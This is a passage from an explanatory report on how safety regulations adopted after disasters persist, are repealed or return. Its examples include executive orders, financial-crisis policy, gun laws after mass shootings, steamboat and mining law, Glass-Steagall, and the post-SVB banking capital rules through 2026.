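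Ragusa added that if the core of the two laws survived the current Congress, the chance of repeal in 2027 and 2028 would drop dramatically. That seems inconsistent with a ten-year window, since both laws will be only five years old in 2027.

### Agency rules and executive orders

Agency rules have no equivalent of the referendum data. The best available numbers are counts of repeals under the Congressional Review Act. By the end of 2025, Congress had used the act to repeal 42 rules, all within two years of the White House changing parties. The first, repealed in 2001, was a workplace safety rule on injuries from lifting and repetitive work. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has not issued another general standard on the subject in the 25 years since.

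Agencies issue several thousand rules a year, so even the 22 repealed under the Congressional Review Act in 2025 are a tiny share. The act's record is also poor evidence of whether older rules are less likely to be repealed, because the act normally applies only to new ones.

Executive orders seem to be the least secure policies, and presidents repeatedly revoke and reinstate some of them. Since 1985, Republican presidents have imposed the "Mexico City policy", which bars federal money for foreign organizations that provide or promote abortion, and Democratic presidents have lifted it. The political scientist David Foster asks why other unilateral policies last even when a successor wants to end them. He argues that a policy's legal form matters less than the strength of its supporters.

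Foster sets this out in a model with two governments, one after the other. Policy is a point on a line, current policy is at zero, and negative numbers are what the first president wants. Congress starts at 1 and is therefore opposed. A group in favor of the policy, with strength *s*, and a group against it, with strength *o*, both lobby, and each pulls politicians toward its side in proportion to its strength. Congress ends up at

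1 + *o* − *s*.

The president can act alone, but only as far as −0.5. In Foster's worked example, *o* is 2, so Congress ends up at 3 − *s* and passes a law going beyond −0.5 only if *s* is greater than 3.5. If the supporters are weaker than that, they have to settle for presidential action.

Then a government opposed to the policy takes over both the White House and Congress, again starting from 1. A policy can strengthen the group that wanted it, for example by creating an industry with money to lobby. Foster calls the size of this effect *β*. In the example, a policy of −0.5 moves the balance between the groups by *β*, so the new government ends up at 3 − *s* − *β*. The policy survives only if that is below −0.5, or in other words if

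*β* > 3.5 − *s*.

With *s* at 2.5, the policy needs a *β* above 1. If *β* is zero, presidential action never survives. Laws always survive in the model, because a group strong enough to get one past a hostile Congress is strong enough to defend it later. A comparison of the two would therefore show laws lasting longer, even though the model gives them no extra legal protection.

Foster's main case is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal law against people complying with state legalization. Cannabis businesses grew and spent more on lobbying. In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the instructions. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not supported legalization in 2012, responded by holding up 20 Justice Department nominations for three months, until the administration promised to leave his state's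 industry alone. By January 2020, two years after the withdrawal, prosecutors had not visibly resumed enforcement.

This is one case, which Foster chose to illustrate the theory, and it involves a policy that created a profitable industry. Most safety rules impose costs on an industry, and the people they protect gain no money to lobby with. Some rules build a constituency, such as firms that sell monitoring equipment or companies that have already paid to comply and don't want cheaper rivals. But *β* is probably small for most safety rules, which would make those that rest on an executive order very vulnerable to reversal.

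In statistical work that Foster summarizes, the political scientist Sharece Thrower found that presidents are less likely to revoke orders that a predecessor issued while facing a hostile Congress. Thrower's explanation is that such orders are more moderate. Foster adds that a president who cannot get laws passed may pick policies likely to build support for themselves. Freitas-Groff mentions research that found an even lower repeal rate for executive orders than he found for ballot measures. The low rate does not establish that the orders mattered, because many deal with routine administration and give a successor no reason to revoke them, and another president might have issued the same orders anyway.

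### Why disaster rules may behave differently

None of these researchers separated policies that followed a disaster from the rest, and there are reasons to think such policies could last longer or shorter than others. Votes after a disaster are often lopsided. In 2002, the Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its response to the Enron and WorldCom accounting frauds, by 99 to 0. Regression discontinuity cannot measure the effect of passing a law like that, because no comparable law narrowly failed.

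Foster's result that laws always survive also depends on the supporters keeping the strength they started with. After a disaster, much of that strength comes from public alarm, which fades. Supporters who passed a rule with *s* at 4 might have to defend it a few years later with *s* at 2. In Freitas-Groff's account, however, policies stay in place because alarm fades on all sides. Whether disaster rules last longer or shorter than ordinary ones depends on how much attention the regulated companies keep giving them, which none of these studies measured.

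The studies also cannot show how often repealed laws return. Ragusa and Birkhead recorded when Congress repealed a law but did not set out to track whether it came back. Narrowly rejected referendums are the closest substitute, but an imperfect one. A repealed rule leaves behind trained inspectors, written procedures and companies that already know how to comply, which make it easier to restore than a new rule is to introduce. It also leaves behind opponents who have already defeated it once and know how they did it.

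## Studies of lawmaking after disasters

Freitas-Groff and Ragusa could study votes and repeals without asking what had prompted a law. Other researchers start with a disaster and study what lawmakers did next. Most follow events for only a few years, so they learn more about whether rules appear than about whether they return.

### Financial policy in 94 countries

*Financial Policymaking After Crises* (Saka, Ji and De Grauwe, 2020) is the widest comparison, and it covers financial crises. It combines two datasets that score how far each country has liberalized finance each year, from 0 (tight government control) to 1 (no government control). The scores cover seven areas: credit controls, interest-rate controls, barriers to new banks, cross-border money flows, state ownership of banks, bank supervision and securities markets. The data run from 1973 to 2015, and the dates of 105 banking crises,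 121 currency crises and 38 government debt crises come from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) list.

Most countries were loosening financial rules for much of this period, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. A country that had been loosening fast and then stopped after a crisis has responded to the crisis, even if its score never fell. The economists therefore gave each country its own trend and measured departures from it. In simplified form,

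score = *β*₁ × after + *β*₀ × before + country trend + fixed differences between countries, years and policy areas.

Here "after" equals 1 in the five years from the start of a crisis, and "before" equals 1 in the five years leading up to it. Each equals 0 in all other years. The effect of a crisis is *β*₁ − *β*₀.

On average, a crisis lowered the score by about 0.03, compared with an average score of 0.58. The drop was largest after government debt crises (0.064) and smaller after currency crises (0.036) and banking crises (0.021). These changes are modest, but the score averages seven areas, which can hide a large change in one of them. For example, a cut of 0.2 in one area alone would lower a country's score by only about 0.03. The index also covers more than safety rules. Nationalizing a failing bank or capping interest rates lowers the score too.

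The drop appeared only in democracies, and it grew as countries became more democratic. Saka and colleagues infer that voters who have lost savings or jobs demand action, and that elected governments have to respond. They admit that this comparison is weak, because democracies differ from autocracies in many ways besides holding elections.

### Leaders who cannot run again

To separate what voters want from what politicians want for themselves, the economists used term limits. Their model, which they adapt from the economist Timothy Besley, has two kinds of politician. One always does what voters want. The other can collect a private reward, such as a favor from an interest group, by acting against voters, but then loses the next election. This self-serving politician behaves well only when the reward on offer is worth less than the prospect of another term. If *π* is the share of public-spirited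 politicians and *z* is the chance that the reward is too small to tempt the others, then

chance that policy serves the public = *π* + (1 − *π*)*z* when the leader can run again, and *π* when the leader cannot.

If half of politicians are public-spirited and *z* is 0.6, the chance is 80 percent for a leader who can run again and 50 percent for one in a final term.

In the data, democratic leaders in their final permitted term tightened control of finance almost four times as much after a crisis as leaders who could run again. This might only mean that leaders with no election ahead are freer to confront the banks, but the timing and type of their measures are better evidence of self-interest. Leaders who could run again responded at once, mainly by tightening bank supervision and controlling cross-border flows of money, which are plausible ways to make finance safer. The extra measures under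 term-limited leaders began about three years after the crisis, too late to be an emergency response, and were largely interest-rate controls and barriers to new banks. Barriers to entry protect existing banks from competitors, and caps on deposit rates let them pay savers less.

Saka and colleagues found that term-limited leaders behaved like other leaders in normal times and in the years before a crisis. The extra measures were larger in countries where more banks had former politicians on their boards. This is consistent with leaders favoring future employers, but several of the estimates were imprecise, and the data on boards came only from 2006. Leaders faced a binding term limit in only 21 places in the sample, 15 of them in Latin America, so the result may not carry over to a parliamentary system such as Britain's.

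The response of leaders who could run again faded within about five years, but the later measures under term-limited leaders did not. In VoxEU, the three economists suggest that the early measures were meant to be temporary. The index records only how tight policy was, so it can't show whether the measures ended as planned or because of the kind of lobbying Coffee expects. Either way, an unusually large share of the crisis rules still in force some years later may suit established firms. Foster's model would predict the same, since a barrier to entry enriches the people who will later lobby to keep it.

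### The Bubble Act

Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 is one of the oldest examples of a rule that served an established firm. *Regulatory Cycles: Revisiting the Political Economy of Financial Crises* (Dagher, 2018), a survey of ten financial booms and busts, describes its origins. The South Sea Company had a monopoly on trade with Spanish America that earned it almost nothing, and its real business was taking over government debt. Its share price rose from £120 in January 1720 to around £550 in early June, while it gave politicians shares and bribes. Smaller companies sprang up and competed for the same investors, so the South Sea Company pressed Parliament to restrain them.

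The act required new joint-stock companies to get Parliament's approval and barred companies from activities outside their charters. The Attorney General then prosecuted three of the smaller companies. The prosecutions set off a panic that also brought down the South Sea Company's shares, and the bank that handled its business had failed by September. Parliament had passed the act partly to prop up one company's shares, but kept it for another century. Dagher attributes the act's survival to the hostility toward finance that followed the crash.

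Early in 1825, during a craze for Latin American bonds and mining shares, some legislators wanted to enforce the Bubble Act more strictly. Members of Parliament with stakes in the new companies resisted, and Parliament repealed the act in June. Historians disagree about how much it still restrained anyone by then. A panic followed in the last quarter of the year, and by the end of 1826 nearly a tenth of English banks had failed.

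Parliament did not bring the Bubble Act back. In 1826 it allowed banks with more than six partners to open at least 65 miles from London, ending part of the Bank of England's monopoly, because larger banks could better withstand a run. Panics in 1836, 1847 and 1857 each led to further changes in banking law. Anyone counting how often rules return would have to decide whether these laws replaced the Bubble Act. They addressed the same danger, but the 1826 law did so by loosening a restriction.

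### Ten famous crises

The other crises in Dagher's survey are the Great Depression, the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis in the United States, and one crisis each in Japan, Sweden, South Korea, Ireland and Spain. In most of them, governments loosened rules, weakened supervision and subsidized credit during the boom, then rebuilt the rules after the crash. Voters nearly always threw out the governing party. The number of staff at American financial regulators fell for more than a decade after the savings-bank failures of the 1980s, returned to its mid-1980s level at the height of the housing boom, and rose again after 2008. But staffing can be a misleading measure of oversight. In Ireland, spending on regulators' staff kept rising during a boom in which the government openly promoted light-touch regulation.

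Sweden fits the pattern least. It deregulated rapidly in the early 1980s and removed the limits on bank lending in 1985, and property prices soared. When the boom ended, loan losses reached about 12 percent of a year's national output. But Dagher found little evidence that supervision had decayed or that bankers had written the new policy. After the crash, Sweden continued to liberalize under stricter oversight. It also issued a blanket guarantee of bank debts, which it replaced in 1996 with deposit insurance that the banks paid for. A tally of lapsed crisis measures would include that guarantee, even though Sweden withdrew it because the emergency was over.

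Dagher suggests that low corruption and strong institutions protected Sweden from the usual cycle. The crisis was also due in large part to Sweden's attempt to hold a fixed exchange rate while prices and wages rose quickly, so there was less reason to blame the banking rules. With only one exception, we can't tell which explanation is right.

Dagher's choice of crises limits what his survey can prove. He started from a well-known list of the ten biggest financial bubbles, dropped three episodes, split the booms of the 2000s by country and added the British crisis of 1825. Every case is therefore a boom that ended in a famous crash, and the survey leaves out any rules that survived a boom that ended quietly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments loosened rules in 25 of 50 booms, and that 10 of those 25 ended in a crash, compared with 2 of the other 25. A survey of the 12 crashes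 would find loosening in 10 of them, or 83 percent, although governments loosened rules in only half of all booms.

Choosing famous crises also exaggerates how often lawmakers respond. In Dagher's own statistical comparison across countries, rules tended to tighten more after crises that cost taxpayers more. The biggest crashes are therefore the most likely to bring new laws, and smaller ones may often pass with little change. The comparison across 94 countries is less exposed to this problem because it includes every crisis on the IMF's list, and its average effect is small.

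### Gun laws after mass shootings

Mass shootings allow a cleaner test than financial crises because they are sudden and the states where they occur can be compared with other states under the same federal law. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied 169 shootings between 1989 and 2014 in which at least four people died, excluding gang and drug killings and most family murders. They also gathered 20,409 state gun bills, 3,199 of which became law. Eight readers who did not know the study's purpose classified the laws from summaries, with two readers assigned to each law. The economists compared bills and laws in the year after a shooting with those in other years and other states.

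A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. More deaths and more television coverage were associated with more bills. Mass shootings caused 0.13 percent of American gun deaths in the period studied, yet by a rough estimate each mass shooting death prompted as many bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

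Luca and colleagues found that where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a mass shooting. They found no significant change in the laws passed by Democratic legislatures, and no significant overall rise in laws tightening restrictions. Such laws did increase after shootings with ten or more deaths, but that result comes from only 11 cases.

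Many Republican voters believe that armed citizens prevent shootings, so they see looser gun laws as a response to the disaster. Gun owners' groups have also been larger and better organized than groups that want stricter laws. A legislature can both tighten and loosen gun laws after the same shooting. Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 within weeks of the 2018 shooting at a school in Parkland, and a year later it let trained teachers carry guns in schools.

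The finding has limits. The two readers disagreed about nearly half of the laws, and the economists could use only 37 percent of them to judge whether gun rules became stricter or looser. They counted minor and major laws equally. Their method also excludes national reactions. For example, it treats Maryland as a comparison state for the Sandy Hook school shooting in Connecticut, although Maryland banned many semi-automatic rifles in 2013 after that shooting. The balance between stricter and looser laws may have changed since 2014. In the UCLA Anderson Review, Poliquin expected campaigners for stricter laws to be better prepared after future shootings. According to the same article, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions opposing enforcement of new gun restrictions. Such resolutions can weaken a law without repealing it.

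The opening that Birkland describes after a focusing event can lead to looser rules as well as stricter ones, depending on who holds power.

### Disasters with and without advocates

Birkland's 1997 book helps explain why some disasters produce rules and others mainly produce relief money. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and concluded that a disaster changes policy mostly when an organized group is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers formed such a group for earthquakes. After earthquakes in Alaska and in San Fernando, California, Congress set up a national program in 1977 to study and reduce the danger. It didn't create a windstorm program, modeled on the earthquake one, until 2004, although hurricanes strike the United States far more often than damaging earthquakes do.

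Birkland argues in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) that even earthquakes and hurricanes together have had little effect on prevention. The best time to change building standards and land use is while a town is rebuilding, but that is when residents and officials most want their old lives back. As in finance, members of Congress gain more from relief than from prevention. A 1988 law funded prevention only after a disaster had struck, and from 1988 to mid-1996 this funding was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. Congress increased the share after the 1993 Midwest floods. It did so again in 2000, when it also created a fund for prevention work before disasters.

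A measure with few defenders can be ended easily, as Project Impact was. The Federal Emergency Management Agency started the program in 1997 to bring local governments and businesses together to prepare for disasters. Seattle took part, and supporters credited the program with limiting damage there when an earthquake hit western Washington in 2001. The Bush administration ended it that same year, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million in funding. Birkland notes that the program was the agency director's initiative, that no law required it, and that few local supporters fought for it. It was not a safety rule, because it offered money and advice without imposing duties, but a rule that depended on one official would have been similarly vulnerable.

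### Steamboats, mines and reactors

Steamboat rules, by contrast, became stronger after each disaster and were not removed in between. On April 25, 1838, the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. That summer Congress made steamboat inspections mandatory, an issue President Van Buren had already urged it to address. The act required inspectors to ensure that hulls were sound and boilers safe, but didn't define either term. Federal judges appointed the inspectors locally, so standards varied by region, and qualified candidates were scarce because people who understood steamboats often had money invested in them.

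In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River while racing a rival boat, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. It specified which metals builders could use for boilers, required a pressure test, licensed pilots and engineers, and set the number of lifeboats. Inspection remained mostly local. On April 27, 1865, the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons, and by common estimates more than 1,700 died. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service, whose duties later passed to the Coast Guard.

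The deadliest accident, the loss of the *Sultana*, brought the slowest response. The ship sank within two weeks of Lincoln's assassination, as the Civil War was ending, and newspapers gave it little space. This fits Birkland's view that a disaster needs attention as well as victims to prompt new laws. The sequence also resembles Higgs's ratchet, except that the law was never rolled back, and any weakening came from poor enforcement.

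American coal-mining law developed in a similar way. In 1952, after an explosion in Illinois killed 119 miners, Congress gave federal inspectors limited powers to enforce safety rules. It gave them much stronger powers in 1969, after 78 miners died at Farmington, West Virginia, and added emergency requirements in 2006, after the Sago mine disaster. For mining, aviation and nuclear power, nobody appears to have published the share of post-accident rules that governments later weakened, or the share that returned.

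Nuclear power does provide one clear case of a safety rule returning after a disaster. A 2002 German law limited the remaining output of the country's reactors, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany reversed course. By August, less than a year after the extension, it had restored the phase-out in a stricter form, with fixed closing dates.

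### Evidence on the four stages

Disasters reliably produce proposals, but the adoption of binding rules is less certain. Nearly all of Dagher's ten crises led to an overhaul, but in the 94-country data the response is small on average, and state legislatures did not pass significantly more gun restrictions after mass shootings. These findings probably differ partly because of which cases were chosen and partly because of who was in office.

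The evidence varies too much to give a single rate at which rules weaken. The publicly driven response to a financial crisis faded within about five years, but the Bubble Act lasted 105 years, and Congress kept building on the steamboat laws. Repeal was most common where an industry stood to gain a lot in a boom, though Dagher's selection method exaggerates that pattern.

Only a few of these cases help show whether lost rules return. Only Britain and the United States appear more than once among Dagher's ten crises, so only they could show a rule lost in one boom and restored after the next crash. Britain did not revive the Bubble Act, and after 2008 Congress wrote new banking rules without restoring the old separation between commercial and investment banks. Germany restored its nuclear phase-out within months. These cases fit Pierson's expectation that reinstatement gets harder as people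 adapt to a repeal, but three cases are far too few to establish it.

None of these researchers followed a restored rule over time, so there is almost no evidence on whether such rules last. Germany's nuclear phase-out survived the 2022 energy crisis. The government postponed the final closures by only a few months, and the last three reactors shut down in April 2023.

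## Banking rules from Glass-Steagall to Basel III

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress adopted a narrower rule instead of rebuilding the barrier between commercial and investment banks that it had removed in 1999. It also imposed stricter requirements on mid-sized banks, which it and the Federal Reserve loosened in 2018 and 2019. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), one of the banks that had benefited from the loosening, collapsed in March 2023, and regulators have argued since then about how many of the requirements to restore.

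### The 1933 separation

A commercial bank takes deposits and makes loans. An investment bank helps companies and governments sell shares and bonds, often by underwriting them, which means buying a whole issue and reselling it. In the 1920s many large American banks did both, usually through affiliated companies. After the 1929 crash and the bank failures that followed, a Senate investigation publicized cases in which banks had sold bad securities to their own customers. Congress passed the Banking Act in June 1933, and four of its sections became known as Glass-Steagall:

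- Section 16 barred national banks from underwriting or dealing in most securities other than government bonds.
- Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in that business.
- Section 21 barred securities firms from taking deposits.
- Section 32 barred banks and securities firms from sharing directors or officers.

Later research cast doubt on the diagnosis. The economist Eugene White found that about 26 percent of all national banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but only about 7 percent of those with large securities businesses. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found that bonds underwritten by banks' affiliates defaulted less often than similar bonds from independent investment banks. If they are right, Glass-Steagall is an example of what Romano fears, a crisis law that rested on a mistake and lasted for decades.

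The Fed began to weaken Glass-Steagall long before Congress did. In 1987 it interpreted the phrase "engaged principally" loosely enough to let banks own affiliates that earned up to 5 percent of their revenue from underwriting otherwise forbidden securities. It raised the limit to 10 percent in 1989 and 25 percent in 1996. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned a large securities firm, to form Citigroup, which would have had to sell businesses within a few years unless the law changed. Congress repealed sections 20 and 32 in November 1999.

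Sections 16 and 21 of Glass-Steagall are still law. A bank and a securities firm can now belong to the same group, but the bank itself still can't underwrite most corporate shares and bonds. The "repeal of Glass-Steagall" therefore removed only half of it, and the Fed had already made that half much weaker over the previous 12 years.

### What the Volcker rule restored

Many of the firms that failed in 2008 would have been legal under Glass-Steagall, which is a problem for the view that its repeal caused the crisis. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks, and Washington Mutual was a mortgage lender. Supporters of separation reply that the repeal let the biggest banks grow bigger and brought traders' habits into firms with insured deposits. Citigroup, one of the biggest banks, needed $45 billion in government capital.

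Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Fed, proposed a narrower limit, and Congress included it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Volcker rule bars banks and their affiliates from trading for their own short-term profit and from holding more than small stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. They may still underwrite securities, hold them to trade with customers, hedge their own risks and trade government bonds.

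The Volcker rule restored the principle that a firm with government-insured deposits should stay out of some parts of the securities business. It did not restore the separation between commercial and investment banking, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America both own large investment banks. In one respect it goes further than the 1933 law, which never limited what an independent investment bank did with its own money. The Volcker rule covers Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley because they became bank holding companies during the 2008 crisis.

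This is a clear but slow case of replacement. Five agencies took until December 2013 to write the detailed rule, and banks had until July 2015 to comply with the trading ban, almost 16 years after the repeal. Congress began weakening the ban in 2018 by exempting most banks with no more than $10 billion in assets. In 2019 the agencies simplified the test of what counts as forbidden trading, and in 2020 they let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including venture capital funds. The ban itself remains in the statute, so agencies can trim its details but only Congress can remove it.

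Senators Elizabeth Warren and John McCain introduced a bill to fully restore the separation in 2013, and in 2016 both parties' platforms endorsed some version of the idea. Neither chamber passed the bill. By then, restoring the separation would have meant breaking up several of the country's largest companies, and Pierson expects this kind of obstacle to grow with each year after a repeal.

### The $50 billion threshold

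Dodd-Frank also required the Fed to set stricter standards for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), cash reserves, annual stress tests and "living wills", which are plans for winding the company down if it fails.

Many people thought the threshold was too low, including Barney Frank, one of the law's two sponsors. (He later joined the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB.) A $60 billion bank that lends to local businesses has little in common with JPMorgan, and the cost of compliance gave banks near the threshold a reason to stop growing or to merge into a much bigger bank. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked a Senate committee to raise the threshold in 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets.

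Congress raised the asset threshold for the stricter standards to $250 billion in May 2018. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31, with 17 members of the Democratic caucus in favor. Banks with less than $100 billion were exempted at once, and those between $100 billion and $250 billion were to be exempted 18 months later. But the Fed could keep or restore any of the standards for this middle group by rule, without a new law.

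In October 2019 the Fed used its freedom to loosen the rules for large banks. It sorted them into four categories and gave the lightest treatment to Category IV, which covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets that don't meet the tests for a higher category. It also relaxed some rules for banks with more than $250 billion, though the 2018 law did not require this. Governor Lael Brainard voted against the change.

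SVB grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It would have faced the stricter standards throughout under the old $50 billion threshold, but under the new threshold it faced a reduced set and had years to prepare for them.

### Would the old rules have saved Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology companies when interest rates were near zero and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. When rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of them at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and would raise new capital. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more. On March 10, California's regulator closed the bank, which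 had about $209 billion in assets.

The White House's *President Biden Urges Regulators to Reverse Trump Administration Weakening of Common-Sense Safeguards*, a fact sheet issued on March 30, blames the loosening for SVB's thin cash reserves and points out that the bank had never gone through a full Fed stress test. Biden's officials had an interest in blaming their predecessors, but Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reached a similar view in the Fed's own review in April. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who were slow to see the problems and to force the bank to fix them. He also argued that the 2019 changes had lowered standards and encouraged less assertive supervision.

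Each of the old rules would have worked differently, so they have to be judged separately. The liquidity rule requires

high-quality liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days ≥ 100 percent.

The Fed estimated that under the full rule SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. Bill Nelson, the chief economist of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, had calculated that SVB would have passed. Outsiders had to guess at the mix of deposits from public filings. The answer also depends on which version of the rule would have applied, since most banks with less than $250 billion in assets had faced a milder one before 2019. Both versions assume much slower withdrawals than SVB suffered. The full rule assumes that 40 percent of a typical company's uninsured deposits will leave within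 a month, whereas SVB's customers tried to take out roughly 85 percent of all deposits in two days. If the rule had helped, it would have been by making the bank hold more cash and fewer long-term bonds beforehand.

An earlier stress test might not have revealed SVB's exposure to rising interest rates. The Fed's test scenarios in those years assumed that rates would fall in a recession, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

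The capital rule is the most relevant because it concerns the bonds. Banks label most bonds either "available for sale" or "held to maturity". Losses on available-for-sale bonds reduce the equity a bank reports to shareholders even before it sells the bonds. Losses on held-to-maturity bonds generally do not, so they stay out of regulatory capital at every bank. SVB had also chosen, as the rules allowed, to exclude losses on its available-for-sale bonds from regulatory capital. At the end of 2022 it had unrealized losses of about $2.5 billion on available-for-sale bonds and about $15 billion on held-to-maturity bonds. Counting only the available-for-sale losses would have lowered its main capital ratio from about 12 percent to about 10.4 percent, still far above the required 7 percent. Counting both would have left it with almost no capital.

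Barr concluded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor appointed by Trump, blamed both bank managers and the supervisors who had failed to use the powers they had. Examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms of SVB when it failed, which supports Bowman's point, although Barr could answer that the loosening was one reason they had not pressed harder. An outside review later found that the division of authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks had weakened supervision, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报, 2026). Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, responded by simplifying the chain of command and making named officials responsible for decisions that committees used to make.

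The old rules would probably have made SVB somewhat safer, but it's hard to name one that would clearly have saved it. Because of that uncertainty, opponents could argue against restoring the rules without denying the disaster.

### The attempted return

The White House asked regulators to reinstate the liquidity rules, annual stress tests and living wills for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, and to strengthen capital rules after a considerable transition period. It noted that regulators could do all of this under existing law, which mattered because Congress was unlikely to change the law. Warren and Representative Katie Porter had introduced a bill on March 14 to repeal the main part of the 2018 law, but Republicans controlled the House, several Democratic senators who had voted for the law were still in office, and neither chamber voted on the bill.

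The agencies had the power to act and nearly two years to do so. The requests had the following status by early December 2026.

| What the White House requested in March 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Liquidity rules for banks of $100–250 billion | Not restored |
| Annual stress tests for the same banks | Not restored |
| Living wills for their parent companies | Not restored. The deposit insurer required fuller plans from the banks themselves in 2024, then waived parts of that rule in 2025 |
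| Stronger capital rules | Proposed in 2023, then replaced by weaker proposals |
| Shorter grace periods for fast-growing banks | Not adopted |
| Long-term debt, to absorb losses, at more banks | Proposed in August 2023, unfinished when Biden left office |
| Sparing community banks the cost of the failures | Adopted in November 2023 |

Regulators fully met only one request, which concerned who should pay for past failures. Birkland found the same preference for relief over prevention after earthquakes and floods.

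The most ambitious proposal concerned capital. In July 2023 the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed new rules for every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. The rules would have put into effect the last parts of Basel III, the international standards that bank supervisors agreed on after the 2008 crisis, and made mid-sized banks count unrealized losses on bonds available for sale in their capital. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), the agencies expected the main capital requirement to rise by 16 percent across the affected companies. Most of the increase would have fallen on the largest banks, while the requirement for mid-sized American banks would have risen by about 6 percent.

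If the main goal was to fix the problem SVB had exposed, combining the two projects was probably a mistake. The increase at the largest banks brought in the industry's most powerful lobbyists, who ran television advertisements against the plan. In September 2024 Barr announced that the increase for the largest banks would fall to 9 percent, and that banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets would be exempt from everything except the requirement to count unrealized losses. The agencies had not issued the new version when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

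EPA also needed about three years for its chemical accident rule, but it finished in March 2024, ten months before the change of president. The bank regulators started later, after a disaster more than halfway through Biden's term, and were still negotiating among themselves in late 2024.

### The 2026 capital rules

On March 19, 2026, the three agencies issued new proposals that rescinded the 2023 plan, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors the change. The Fed's board approved them six to one, with Barr dissenting, according to *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Only the largest banks would have to use the full Basel III method, and others could choose it.

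The rules are not yet final. Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the Fed should finish them within the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). The board then scheduled a vote for December 10 (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter).

The proposal keeps the requirement on unrealized losses that Barr wanted. The law firm Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026) links that requirement directly to the proposals that followed the 2023 bank failures. The table uses the four size categories from 2019, as set out in the agencies' formal notice in the Federal Register, *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026).

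| Category | Banks covered | Must count unrealized losses on bonds available for sale now | Under the March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The American banks whose failure would most threaten the global system | Yes | Yes |
| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in cross-border activity | Yes | Yes |
| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in certain riskier funding or activities | No | Yes, phased in |
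| IV | Other banks with $100 billion or more in assets | No | Yes, phased in |

This would restore a duty that some Category III banks had before 2019, but it would be new for many Category IV banks, because the old rule generally applied only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or large foreign business. In a strict count, it would therefore be partly a reinstatement and partly an extension.

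The phase-in lasts five years, and if the rule starts in January 2027 it would apply fully in 2032, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). During that time

capital that counts = *E* − *p* × *A*,

where *E* is the bank's common equity after unrealized gains and losses, *A* is the accumulated gain (or loss, as a negative number), and *p* is the share that the bank may still ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has $10 billion of equity before it loses $2 billion on bonds it has not sold. Then *E* is 8 and *A* is −2. If the bank may ignore the whole loss, its capital is 8 + 2 = $10 billion. If *p* is half, it is $9 billion, and when *p* reaches zero it is $8 billion.

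The agencies argue in the notice that ignoring these losses can lead a bank to put off selling bonds that have lost value until it needs the cash and has to sell, because a sale would make the loss count at once. SVB did this. But the proposal covers bonds available for sale, and SVB's losses were far larger on bonds held to maturity, which the calculation would generally still exclude. If the proposed rule had been in force in 2022, SVB's capital would still have looked ample. The rule would also give banks a reason to label more of their bonds as held to maturity.

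Mid-sized banks would also need less capital overall, even with the new duty, because the agencies are changing how they weigh risk:

required capital = required ratio × sum of (each asset × its risk weight).

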